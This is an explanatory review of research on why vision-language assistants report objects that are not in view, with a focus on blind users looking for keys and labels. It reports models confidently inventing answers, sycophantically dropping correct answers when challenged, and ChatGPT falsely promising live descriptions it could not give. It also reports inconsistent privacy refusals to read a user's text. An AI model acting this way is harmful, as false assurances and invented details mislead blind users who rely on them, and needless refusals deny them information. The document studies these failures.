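The column for things out of frame or hidden is the closest to a search for missing keys. The two commercial models declined just over half of those questions. They did worse on small or blurred details, where Gemini 3.8 Flash declined only about one in five questions. This is worrying for people who use an assistant to read labels. On the first-person clips alone, the overall rates of declining fell to 42.4% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 32.7% for Gemini.

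LLaVA-Video-7B was tested on both ClueProbe and blind people's household videos. It scored 7.7 on missing things in the household test and declined 5.1% of the unanswerable questions in ClueProbe. The two measures differ, but the similar results suggest that ClueProbe is not much easier and that the commercial models' higher rates reflect a real improvement. The small open models show less sign of improvement. InternVL3.5-8B declined just 5%, although it is newer than every model in the household test.

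Both commercial models might do better with more reasoning or different instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran them with low reasoning effort. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before it answers declined 26.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 10.6% for the ordinary version. All ten models in the study declined far more often when the instructions offered refusal as an option.

ClueProbe has another 429 questions where the answer itself is hidden but something visible narrows it down. In one clip, only the neck and strings of an instrument are visible, so it could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele. The right response is a guess that is clearly worded as one. GPT-6.1 Terra named an answer that fitted the clue for 85.5% of these questions, but it stated a definite answer 92.8% of the time and gave a suitable hedged guess only 3.3% of the time. Someone who can't see the screen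 would therefore hear much the same wording whether the whole instrument was in view or only its neck.

### False premises and wrong suggestions

To test how models handle false premises, Zhang and colleagues took 200 questions that could be answered from the videos and added an event that never happened to each. For a clip of someone playing a guitar, the altered question was what instrument the person keeps playing after the lamp next to the sofa suddenly goes out. GPT-6.1 Terra answered 46.7% of the altered questions as though the event had happened, and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 40.7% that way. Three small open models did so less often, in 19.1% to 37.5% of cases.

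The percentages don't show that the open models are safer here. The instructions asked for a brief and direct answer, which left little room to object to a false detail about a lamp, and "guitar" is still the correct instrument. Ignoring an irrelevant false detail does the user little harm, but telling someone on the stairs why their escalator has stopped could do more, and the percentages don't separate the two cases. Only 33 of the 200 questions introduced a person or animal that was not there, the closest match to an absent object, and the researchers give no separate figure for them.

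The commercial models were much better at rejecting a wrong suggestion when the right answer was in view. In those cases, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted wrong suggestions, such as "Is it an accordion?" at the end of the question about the guitar, 2% of the time and Gemini 1%. When the video didn't show the answer, they accepted the wrong suggestion in 6.1% and 11.0% of cases, and the small open models did so in 19% to 73%. The way a user phrases a question may therefore matter a good deal. If a blind person holds up a tin with its label turned away and asks "Is this the tomato soup?", the model may say "yes" only because the question suggested it.

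Still pictures seem to be easier. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks where an absent object is relative to one in the picture, for example to its left or right. To be correct, the model must say that the object is not there, refuse the comparison or otherwise reject the premise. Two Qwen3-VL models scored 81% and 88% on these questions. Both scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 43, so the test may be small. The model also has only one picture to check, whereas someone searching a room on video needs an answer that covers every frame, including the ones the system skipped.

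### When the camera shows nothing at all

Sometimes the assistant has no usable picture because a finger covers the lens, the phone is in a pocket, or the app has switched off the camera without the user noticing. Zhang and colleagues approximated these situations by replacing the video with ten seconds of black or leaving it out.

Given the black clip, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 43%. Gemini therefore answered or guessed at more than half of the questions, even though the clip showed nothing. Two of the three small open models tested this way never declined, and the third declined 2.5% of the time.

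The models were also tested without the video, but still instructed to answer from it. GPT-6.1 Terra declined only 2.3% of the questions that the video would have answered. It got 38.7% of them right, presumably because many questions about everyday scenes have a likely answer. A user who tests the assistant with a few easy questions might therefore hear enough correct answers to wrongly believe that the camera is working.

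The study didn't test any apps, and an app may have safeguards that the models alone lack, such as a spoken message that the camera is off. But the study shows that developers shouldn't rely on the model to detect when the camera is off.

A good result on black footage also doesn't mean that a model will notice when normal footage doesn't contain the answer. In the part of ClueProbe that compared the two, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about the black clip but only 40% of unanswerable questions about normal footage. Unlike a black screen, a video of a well-lit kitchen has no obvious fault, even if the keys the user is asking about aren't in it.

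### What a "yes" is worth

Even a fairly low rate of false reports can make a "yes" unreliable, because people often search in places where the thing is not. The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate this.

Suppose a woman asks "Are my keys here?" 100 times, pointing the camera at a different place each time, and the keys are in view 10 times. The assistant finds them 90% of the time when they are in view and wrongly reports them 20% of the time when they are not.

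- In the 10 places with keys, she hears 9 correct yeses and 1 wrong no.
- In the 90 places without keys, she hears 18 wrong yeses and 72 correct noes.

That makes 27 yeses, of which 9 are right. A "yes" is therefore correct one time in three, even though the assistant finds the keys nine times out of ten when they are there. In general, if *p* is the share of askings in which the object is in view, *s* the rate at which the assistant finds it and *f* the rate at which it reports it falsely, then

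probability that a "yes" is right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third.

The same assistant is much more trustworthy if the object is usually there. In the table, *s* stays at 90% and the other two quantities vary.

| Object in view in | 5% false reports | 20% false reports | 50% false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of askings | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% of askings | 95% | 82% | 64% |
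| 90% of askings | 99% | 98% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the false-report rate hardly matters. This row fits someone who puts their keys on the same hook every evening and asks only to confirm they are there. They could use a poor assistant for months and find it almost always right, then lose the keys one day and get a false "yes" in place after place. Many benchmarks are closer to the bottom row than to the top, because most of their questions are about things that appear in the video.

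Nobody has measured *p* for blind people's searches, and the published tests don't give *f* directly. The nearest figures are the rates at which models adopted a wrong suggestion when the video didn't show the answer. If those rates applied to searches for lost keys, a "yes" in the top row would be right about 62% of the time with GPT-6.1 Terra (which adopted 6.1% of wrong suggestions), 48% with Gemini 3.8 Flash (11%) and 12% with the worst small model (73%). The suggestions were about details such as what an object was, so the rates for "Are my keys here?" could be higher or lower.

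When the keys are not there, "Where are my keys?" is likely to be a riskier question than "Are my keys here?", because a model has to contradict the assumption that they are there to answer correctly. Any place the model names counts as a "yes" in this calculation. Someone searching for an object is probably better off asking whether it is there.

Asking again can help, but only if the second answer doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. In the made-up example, two yeses in a row about the same place would be right 69% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't when the camera hasn't moved, because whatever misled the model is still in the picture. Asking again from a new angle is a better check, and feeling for the keys is better still, at least for something safe to touch.

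In this example, a "no" is far more reliable, with 72 of 73 correct, but it applies only to what the camera can see. If the keys are under a newspaper on the table, "no" counts as correct, and the woman moves on to the next room without them.

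## Why do models report things that are not there?

When an assistant tells a man that his keys are on the counter when they are actually at the office, the mistake may come from a poor picture, the choice of frames or how developers trained the model. Researchers have proposed five main causes, and several can contribute to the same wrong answer. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

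### Expectations learned from text

A language model learns from text which words tend to go together, so it links kitchens with microwaves and keys with hooks and counters. A clear picture usually makes the right word much more likely than the expected one, but if the picture is unclear, the model can choose the expected word and report an object that is not there.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, looked for this effect inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, while it described 500 photos. They first measured attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token, including the picture tokens, when it computes the next word. The picture received about as much attention when the model named an invented object as when it named a real one. This is evidence against the assumption, held by many researchers, that models invent objects because they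 give the picture too little weight.

The team then used the logit lens, a technique that converts the model's internal numbers for one patch of the picture into the closest word. When the model correctly reported a suitcase, the patches with the most attention decoded to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it wrongly reported a mobile phone, the attention was on a blurry piece of ground that didn't decode to a phone.

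Finally, the researchers masked the patches with the most attention and ran the model again. In about two-thirds of cases the invented object disappeared, which suggests that an unclear patch had prompted it. In the other third, the model still reported the object and its attention moved elsewhere, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none. Expectation alone seems to have been enough in those cases. It probably contributed to the others too, since a blurred round shape could be many things but the model reported a bowl.

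Newer models can produce a whole description without a picture, based only on what is likely to be in it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about pictures without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details, such as number plates and expiry dates, more than 60% of the time. Four leading models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the pictures on six benchmarks, two of them about video.

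These results show that models can answer from text alone when there is no picture, but not how often they do so when there is one. ClueProbe, the test from November 2026, gives some idea. Zhang and colleagues report that when a visible clue narrowed down a hidden answer, ten models named an answer that fitted the clue an average of 77% of the time with the video and 48% without it. The video matters, but the question alone often leads to the same answer. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "guitar" whether it received the right clip, a black one, an unrelated one or none.

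In *EGOILLUSION*, Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke this kind of error with 8,000 questions about more than 1,400 videos from existing collections of egocentric footage. For a video with no hat, annotators changed "Where did the person leave their keys?" to "Why did the person leave their hat?" They also replaced the object someone was handling with another from the same scene, and changed the order of events so that sounds no longer matched actions.

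| | All questions | Identifying objects | Recognising sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.1% | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.4% | 68.1% | 52.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (open) | 58.9% | 69.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 73.9% | not tested |

Many of the questions are yes-or-no questions, so scores near 50% on sounds are little better than guessing. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, one 14 times larger than the other, both scored 58.1%, so model size made no visible difference.

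Seth and colleagues attribute these errors to models' reliance on language, mainly because of an experiment with 200 clips. They added unrelated background sounds or changed the object in the question, and counted an answer as right only if the model was right both before and after the change. The sound changes cut Gemini's score by 32% and MiniCPM's by 28%. But requiring two right answers lowers any imperfect score by itself. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would drop from 50% to 25%. Their review of 1,000 wrong answers also attributed nearly half of the errors to misperceiving what was in the video.

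A model's expectations also help it name things that are there, so suppressing them can make it miss real objects. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) adjusted 32 of the components that direct attention in LLaVA-1.5. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

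### Footage too poor to settle the question

If models invent objects mostly because patches of the image are unclear, they should invent many when shown blind people's videos. The largest test of this is the dataset in *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Visually impaired volunteers, some of them legally blind, filmed 13,413 clips of up to 15 seconds and spoke a question or request in each.

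At least two annotators answered each question. A language model looked for conflicts between their answers, and a third annotator resolved them. The annotators also labelled what kind of visual information the question needed, whether the clip contained the answer and, if not, why not. About 90% of the clips contain the answer. In the rest, the object is most often partly or wholly out of frame, or the clip misses a key detail. For clips with such defects, the annotators added advice on how to film again.

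Gao's team tested ten models on 5,376 of the clips. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, detail and spatial understanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 3.30, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.86 and GPT-4o at 2.76. Most models did best on colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.45 on colour and 2.54 on depth, its weakest area.

The scores by defect, for five of the models, were:

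| Condition of the clip | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoLLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible | 3.36 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.37 | 1.68 |
| Blurred | 2.90 | 2.53 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 1.48 |
| Reflection | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Partly lost | 2.72 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| Too far | 2.48 | 2.39 | 2.36 | 2.24 | 1.56 |
| Too close | 2.73 | 2.81 | 2.92 | 2.79 | 1.62 |
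| Covered | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.54 | 1.82 |

Gao and colleagues call reflections a consistent weakness and attribute it to what remains visible around the glare. Glare may hide only the label on a tin, leaving the shelf around it sharp. The model can then use the surroundings to produce an answer that fits them, and it tends to give a coherent answer rather than one that expresses uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by hiding the surroundings to see whether the wrong answers stopped.

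The results in the table are also less clear-cut than their account. Six of the ten models did worst on reflections. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did worst on objects too far away, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on reflections than on blur. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on objects filmed too close than on clips where the answer was visible. If about one test clip in ten lacks its answer, roughly 540 clips are spread over six defects, so some of these averages may come from very few clips.

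The researchers' most important claim is that models cannot distinguish an object that is absent from one that is badly filmed. Someone searching for keys needs to know the difference, because they should look elsewhere if the keys are absent but film the same spot again if the video is poor. The scores support this claim only indirectly, because they measure how well an answer matches the reference answer, not how often a model confuses the two situations.

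ClueProbe suggests that models do react differently to unclear details and to things out of view, though not in a consistent direction. When the instructions offered refusal as an option, InternVL3.5-8B declined 56% of questions about small or blurred details and 25% of those about things out of frame or hidden. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 65% and 84%, respectively. These rates don't show whether the models gave the right reason for declining.

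### Frames that never reach the model

A good recording doesn't help if the system skips the part that shows the object. Suppose the keys are in view for *d* seconds and the system takes one frame every *g* seconds. If *d* is shorter than *g* and the timing is random, the chance that a frame shows the keys is *d*/*g*. If the system takes 8 frames from a 40-second clip, keys that are in view for one second have a 20% chance of appearing in a frame. With 32 frames, the chance is 80%.

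Skipping frames removes evidence that might have corrected a model's guess, though it can't by itself make the model report keys that aren't on the counter. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with nine open models in *Caved or Convinced*. They inserted two short actions into a longer video and made a second version with the actions swapped, so a user's claim about which came first was true of one version and false of the other. They then kept the number of frames constant but changed their timing, so that the frames showed either both actions or neither.

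When the frames showed the actions, InternVL3 accepted 77% of true claims and 26% of false ones. When the frames missed the actions, it accepted 59% of each, because both versions of the video then gave it identical frames. The researchers also tried replacing only the frames that showed the actions. All five models that had been able to tell the order of the actions completely lost that ability, but they kept it when the researchers replaced the same number of other frames. This is very strong evidence that models make these errors about brief events when the frames they receive miss the action.

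Using more frames helps only if the model can still pick out the important ones. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the order of events fell from about 75% with 16 frames to about 52%, close to guessing, with 24 frames from a longer video at similar spacing, even though the frames still showed both actions.

Skipping frames also lowers scores on blind people's clips, but not dramatically. On VisAssist, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.30 with one frame per second and 2.86 with only the middle frame. Halving the width and height of the frames to 224 pixels reduced its score to 3.20. Gao and colleagues write that Gemini gained the most from higher resolution and VideoLLaMA2 very little, but in their table VideoLLaMA2 gained 0.16 points and Gemini 0.10. These averages cover all kinds of question, so they don't show how many extra objects the models invented.

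A model can also receive the right frames but mix up which part of the video they belong to. *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with adverts and clips joined together, and found such mix-ups more common than a general tendency to answer "yes". If a man films his hall and then his kitchen, the model could therefore tell him that his keys are in the kitchen when the video showed them in the hall.

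### Training questions that nearly always have an answer

After learning from text, a multimodal model trains on pictures and videos paired with questions and answers. The people or models that write these questions usually start from what the picture or video shows, so a question about a mug nearly always comes with a picture or video of one. Because "I can't see one" is rarely the right reply, the model learns to give it a low probability.

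The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 extra questions. For 341 of them, the target reply was that the video could not determine the answer. Under ordinary instructions, the model then declined 74.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 10.6%. They left the vision encoder unchanged, so the improvement can't have come from a better reading of the frames.

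This makes a lack of such examples a likely cause but doesn't prove it, because the extra training may have overridden a tendency that came from somewhere else. Zhang's team did not run a direct test, which would train two copies of a model from scratch on datasets that differ only in how many questions have no answer.

### Do the models simply lean towards "yes"?

A model trained mostly on positive questions could also learn to say "yes" whatever the picture shows. POPE is an older test with questions about whether a given object is in a photo. On one part of it, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 274 of 1,500 questions and "no" to 140 of 1,500, according to *CAST* (2026).

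*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) tested models in two ways on pairs of videos with similar content but different actions. In the yes/no version, a model had to say whether a named action was the main one in each video of the pair. In the multiple-choice version, it picked the action from four options. Most models scored at least 20 points higher on multiple choice. Li, Im and Fazli explain that the models struggle to answer "no" to a similar action when they have no alternatives to compare it with.

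Part of the gap between yes/no and multiple-choice scores comes from how the items are scored. A yes/no item counts as correct only if the model answers "yes" for the video with the action and "no" for the other one, while a multiple-choice item needs just one right answer. The supplement gives a fairer comparison by reporting the share of pairs for which the model got the multiple-choice question right for both videos.

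| Model | Yes/no, right for both videos | Multiple choice, one video | Multiple choice, right for both videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| VILA1.5-13B | 58.5% | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 50.0% | 83.8% | 69.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | 26.6% | 77.6% | 60.0% |

In this comparison, GPT-4o's gap almost disappears and Gemini does better on yes/no questions. The three open models still do 10 to 33 points worse on yes/no questions, so they really are weaker at them.

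Even so, the scores can't show whether the models lean towards "yes". A model that ignored the video and said "yes" 90% of the time would score 9% on the yes/no items, and so would one that said "no" 90% of the time. Video-ChatGPT, the weakest model in the study, scored 9.5%, so it must often have given the same answer to both videos, but that answer could have been either "yes" or "no".

Counts of the models' answers are better evidence. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three image tests where the right answer was "yes" about half the time. Seth and colleagues also report that most of the wrong yes/no answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM were "yes". This is weaker evidence, because "yes" is the only possible wrong answer to a yes/no question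 about something absent.

Chan's team reduced the leaning by changing attention in the last quarter of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation). They shifted attention from the tokens that come before the picture, such as standing instructions, to the picture and the question. Shifting it to the question alone worked better than shifting it to the picture alone, so too little attention to the picture isn't the whole problem. Chan and colleagues note that earlier work only tentatively attributes the leaning to unbalanced training data.

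### Training that rewards agreement

Developers often finish training by having people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model towards the preferred ones. If those judges favour answers that agree with the user, the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong, which is called sycophancy. When a user asks where the keys are, or suggests that they are on the table, the model may then report keys that are not in the video.

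Cao and colleagues show how strongly models can tend to agree with users. Five of the nine models they tested could usually tell which action came first when the user made no claim. When the user made a false claim, four of those five accepted it 82% to 95% of the time, even though the frames showed both actions.

The experiment doesn't show that rewards caused this. LLaVA-NeXT-Video accepted 84% of false claims without extra training on preferred answers and 88% with it, so most of the tendency was present without that training. However, neither version could tell the order of events, and one pair of models is weak evidence. Training on preferences can also reduce the leaning towards "yes", depending on which answers are marked as preferred. It did so for three families of models in *VaPR* (2025).

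A simpler explanation is that models copy content from the question. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes asking models about four waterlilies when the picture shows three. The models often corrected the number in the question when it was small but accepted it when it was larger. Switching off a few attention components involved in copying from the prompt reduced these errors by at least 40%.

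Zhang and colleagues' results also fit copying better than deference to the user. They took questions that the video could not answer and added a claim that it clearly showed the answer. A model that deferred to the user should have declined less often, but GPT-6.1 Terra declined 56% of these questions, up from 40% without the claim. The open models did adopt specific wrong answers that the question suggested. EgoBlind describes it as sycophancy when a model gives directions to a bridge the user is already standing on. The word fits the behaviour, but the cause could equally be copying.

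### Experiments that separate the causes

Cao's team separated the effect of missing frames from that of agreement by changing one and keeping the other constant. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate failures to see from failures to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. All ten of their models answered at least 83% of questions correctly when the answer was in view, but no more than 42% of the same questions without the video. Because this gap shows that the models used the video, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main fault is in judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

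That conclusion may not hold for blind people's footage. ClueProbe's clips come from sighted people, and the frames clearly show the answers to its answerable questions. The low VisAssist scores and the misperceptions in EgoIllusion suggest that failures to see are more common when the picture is worse or the question is misleading.

Other evidence that the fault is in judgement comes from inside the models. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) has 1,404 test pairs made from simulated physics videos. Each pair has one case that can be answered and one that cannot. In half of the pairs, the second video leaves the outcome uncertain because, for example, a wall hides a collision or the clip stops before a die settles. In the other half, the video stays the same but the second question has no answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear. Without instructions about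 declining, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only 13% of questions about outcomes behind a wall, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort declined 6%.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Qwen3-VL-8B to predict which cases could be answered. It scored up to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even on a type of scene it had not trained on. They chose the best layer after seeing the results, which inflates the score. They also shifted the model's internal numbers along the direction associated with missing evidence, and this could make it decline to answer either more often or less often. The signal can therefore affect the answer, but usually has too little influence. The findings also held in Gemma and LLaVA models.

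This supports the training explanation, since a model that detects missing evidence but answers anyway has probably not learned to act on it. Outsiders can't run the same experiment on GPT or Gemini because those models' internal numbers are not public.

The role of rewards for agreement and Gao and colleagues' account of reflections are both still largely guesses. Nobody knows how much each cause contributes when a blind person searches a room, because the experiments that separate the causes used photos, simulations, edited clips or sighted people's videos. Researchers could begin to find out by using VisAssist's labels to pick clips with a known defect, then hiding the surroundings or changing the question to see which wrong answers disappear.

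## What happens when blind people use these systems?

Blind people who try these assistants often get good answers about things they can hold up to the camera, but less dependable help finding things and getting around. Wrong answers tend to sound just like right ones, and even experienced users miss some of them. Most of the evidence comes from photo apps and surveys. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Chang and colleagues observed people using live video.

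### Nine tasks with ChatGPT's live video

Six blind people and two with low vision took part in that study, each in a single two-hour session. They used the video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024. The youngest was 18 and the oldest was in her seventies, and all but one already used apps such as Seeing AI.

Four of the nine tasks were about objects. Participants described a souvenir cup, told two spice bottles apart, sorted four spray bottles by brand and scent, and looked for the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories. The other five were about places. Participants had to find an umbrella in a room, find the stairs or a lift, get an impression of a building's interior, find a sheltered bench outdoors, and learn enough about their surroundings to direct a driver to them.

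Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when needed for safety. They let participants give up on a task and did not report success rates, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also can't show how people would use the assistant at home, where they know the rooms and choose their own questions.

ChatGPT did best when an object was still and the side with the answer faced the camera, as when it compared the chocolate bars or helped a user tilt a label out of the glare. A woman who has been blind since birth learned that her cup showed a city's landmarks. When she turned it round and asked about the other side, ChatGPT described a baseball and linked it to the local team. With a photo app, she would have had to take a second picture.

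Some answers also helped people get around, mainly in combination with their other senses. A woman with a little sight in one eye asked ChatGPT for the front door of a building. She couldn't make out the glass doors it mentioned, so it suggested heading for the bright light. She could see the light, and she reached the door by following it and listening for people coming in. In hallways, participants with canes seldom asked about obstacles they would find with the cane anyway, and asked about signs and lifts instead.

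### Guesses that sound like observations

ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told the woman with some sight that there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forwards and the researchers' recording showed that there was none. It told another woman, who was facing a wooden door, that the lift should be behind it. When she questioned this, ChatGPT said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't always accurate, but this one fits the evidence that models fill gaps by assuming that things that usually appear together are both there.

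The search for the umbrella produced similar guesses. ChatGPT told one participant that it was inside her bed and asked another whether it could be on a coat rack, but the room had neither. A third was pleased when ChatGPT suggested looking under the table or in a bag, and Chang and colleagues count these suggestions as helpful. Both are sensible places to look, but ChatGPT could have suggested them without a camera, and the researchers had put the umbrella on the table in front of her.

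These systems can also answer from general knowledge when the camera can't see the label. One participant asked for the ingredients of two seasonings while showing a side of each bottle that didn't list them. ChatGPT told her what such products usually contain. When she asked it to check the label, it gave much the same list and then asked whether she could read it herself. Telling her to turn the bottles would have been more useful. Another participant asked about the calories in the juice cartons and was told that juice typically has 150 to 170 per serving. That was too high for all the cartons in the task, which had 35, 100 and 100.

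Asking again to check an answer can make the answer worse. A participant held up two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly identified both as ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure that the scent wasn't peppermint citrus. ChatGPT switched to peppermint citrus, claimed that this was also on the label, and later called its first answer a slip. She concluded that it "has a tendency to say yes to what you say". Chang and colleagues call this sycophancy, though ChatGPT may simply have copied the words from her question.

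The cheerful tone made such mistakes harder to catch. ChatGPT told people they were doing great or almost there when it had misled them. One participant worried that someone about to step off an edge would hear the same encouragement.

### Promises to speak up

All eight participants tried to get a running description from ChatGPT, and none succeeded. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but he turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing.

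Another, more suspicious man told ChatGPT that he didn't think it would describe anything new unless he asked a specific question. It assured him that it could describe what the camera showed as he moved. It then described the wall, a screen and part of a table, but stayed silent while he moved the camera around the room. "See? It's lying to me," he told the researchers. Six of the eight participants questioned ChatGPT about this ability and received false assurances.

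The app responded only when someone spoke, so it couldn't have kept these promises however well the model understood the video. The promises also made its silence misleading. One participant asked ChatGPT to tell her about any obstacles in her way, so she could have taken its silence to mean the path was clear.

ChatGPT also repeatedly failed to track what the user had already done. It sent two participants back to parts of the room they had already searched. Outdoors, it told a participant to turn round when she had already done so.

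### Treating the user as sighted

ChatGPT often asked participants to check things by sight. It asked a woman searching for an entrance whether there were any signs or doors in front of her, and told another to check a label for the exact weight. People using screen readers could not access the on-screen warning against using ChatGPT for live navigation.

Several participants tried to prevent this by explaining that they were blind, usually with little effect. One man asked ChatGPT to describe his cup in non-visual language that would make sense to someone who had never seen. It responded as if he were designing a cup and asked what colour or pattern it had. Later it told him that it could hear the sound around him, but when he asked how that worked, it said it couldn't process sound.

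It also advised the woman with some sight to check a sign or ask someone nearby. That can be useful when the camera doesn't show the answer, but she pointed out that it might make a blind person feel dismissed. Telling the user what was missing from the picture would at least let them try to fix that.

### Eighteen questions about an umbrella

One participant looking for an umbrella had to keep asking ChatGPT, "Do you see the umbrella?" because it wouldn't alert her when the umbrella came into view. She asked eighteen times before she found it. Even a fairly accurate assistant has many chances to be wrong when a question is repeated this often.

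Suppose that the umbrella is out of view for the first 17 askings and that each one has a 5% chance of a false "yes". If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 17 without one is 0.95 multiplied by itself 17 times, or about 42%. The chance of at least one false "yes" is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%

To keep that chance below 10%, the assistant would have to give a false "yes" no more than about 0.6% of the time. In ClueProbe, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted wrong suggestions 6.1% of the time when the video didn't show the answer, about ten times that rate, though a question about an umbrella might be easier.

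The errors are probably not independent, because a folded coat that looks like an umbrella can mislead the model every time it is in view. If all 17 answers were right or wrong together, the risk of at least one wrong answer would stay at 5%. Moving the camera to a new part of the room makes the errors more independent and brings that risk closer to 58%.

Earlier turns in the conversation can also affect the answer. A model that has already answered "no" several times may be more likely to do so again, but one that tends to agree with the user may switch to "yes" if the user keeps asking about the umbrella.

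The 5% is only an illustration, because Chang and colleagues report how many times she asked but not what each answer was. ChatGPT may also have missed the umbrella in some of its first 17 answers. The umbrella was on a table in front of her when the task began, so the camera could have shown it before ChatGPT reported it.

### Two weeks of photos and follow-up questions

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of daily use, in which 20 people, 13 blind and seven with low vision, kept diaries for two weeks. They used photos rather than video, in an app the researchers modelled on Seeing AI. GPT-4o described each photo in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it.

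Between October and December 2024, participants made 551 entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. One participant took pictures of boxes while preparing to move house, and another checked on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A sculptor asked how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person.

About 92% of the one-sentence descriptions contained no errors. The answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that the photo contained the answer to 549 of them. The replies to those 549 were as follows:

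| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

Two of the rows add up to 122 replies with false information, or 22.2%. Among the 468 questions that got an actual answer, the share is 26%.

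The table leaves out 77 questions that the photo couldn't answer, although these are the closest to asking about keys that aren't there. If the assistant declined all 77, it gave false information on 19% of all 626 questions. If it made up an answer every time, the figure is 32%.

People most often asked the assistant to read text, and its answers to these questions were the least reliable. Of 156 such questions, 54 got an answer that was at least partly false, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medicine dose. The assistant did better on visual features such as colour, where it answered 77% of questions correctly. Only about 20 questions asked where something was, and nearly a third of the answers to them were wrong or partly wrong.

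When the assistant declined to read text, the reason was usually privacy, so a blind person could be refused text that it was able to read. It refused to read details from one participant's letter but transcribed another's in full, including information about his salary. When text was too unclear to read, it still gave confident-sounding answers, which could be invented.

Participants noticed only some of the errors. They gave a low trust rating to 6% of the entries they completed, typically after acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. One got the wrong seat number on a plane and discovered the mistake during the confusion of boarding.

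Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had the photos, questions and replies, so they could find errors that the users had missed. This makes the study much better evidence of accuracy than a survey. But all the participants were experienced users of such apps, and some contributed far more entries than others. The one-sentence description also encouraged people to ask more questions than they might have asked a commercial app. The accuracy figures are for a GPT-4o version from August 2024. They can't be applied to live video, which adds movement and the choice of frames but also lets the user correct the view immediately.

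### Long answers from Be My AI

Mirchandani (*AI can describe a picture*, October 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, the photo assistant in the Be My Eyes app. The study found that blind users often get long answers instead of the specific information they need. It is very probably *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which is about the same app, comes from the same university and has the same main finding.

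Eleven people took part, four of them totally blind and seven legally blind, a category that includes people with some sight. In the lab, they learned ways to steer the answers, such as asking for less detail or explaining what they were trying to do. They then used Be My AI in daily life for ten days and kept diaries. The researchers analysed 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

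In the diaries, the median user wrote or dictated 10 words per interaction and got 160 back. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is over a minute of listening, although many screen reader users listen faster. Part of the cause is that the app describes the first photo before the user can ask anything, so someone who only wants to find their keys has to listen to a description of the room first. Six participants considered this a serious limitation.

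One woman photographed her home to find a TV remote. She had to work out from a long description of everything else that the remote wasn't in the photo. She told the researchers that just hearing it wasn't visible would have let her move on to the next photo faster. Models often fail to give that answer when something is absent.

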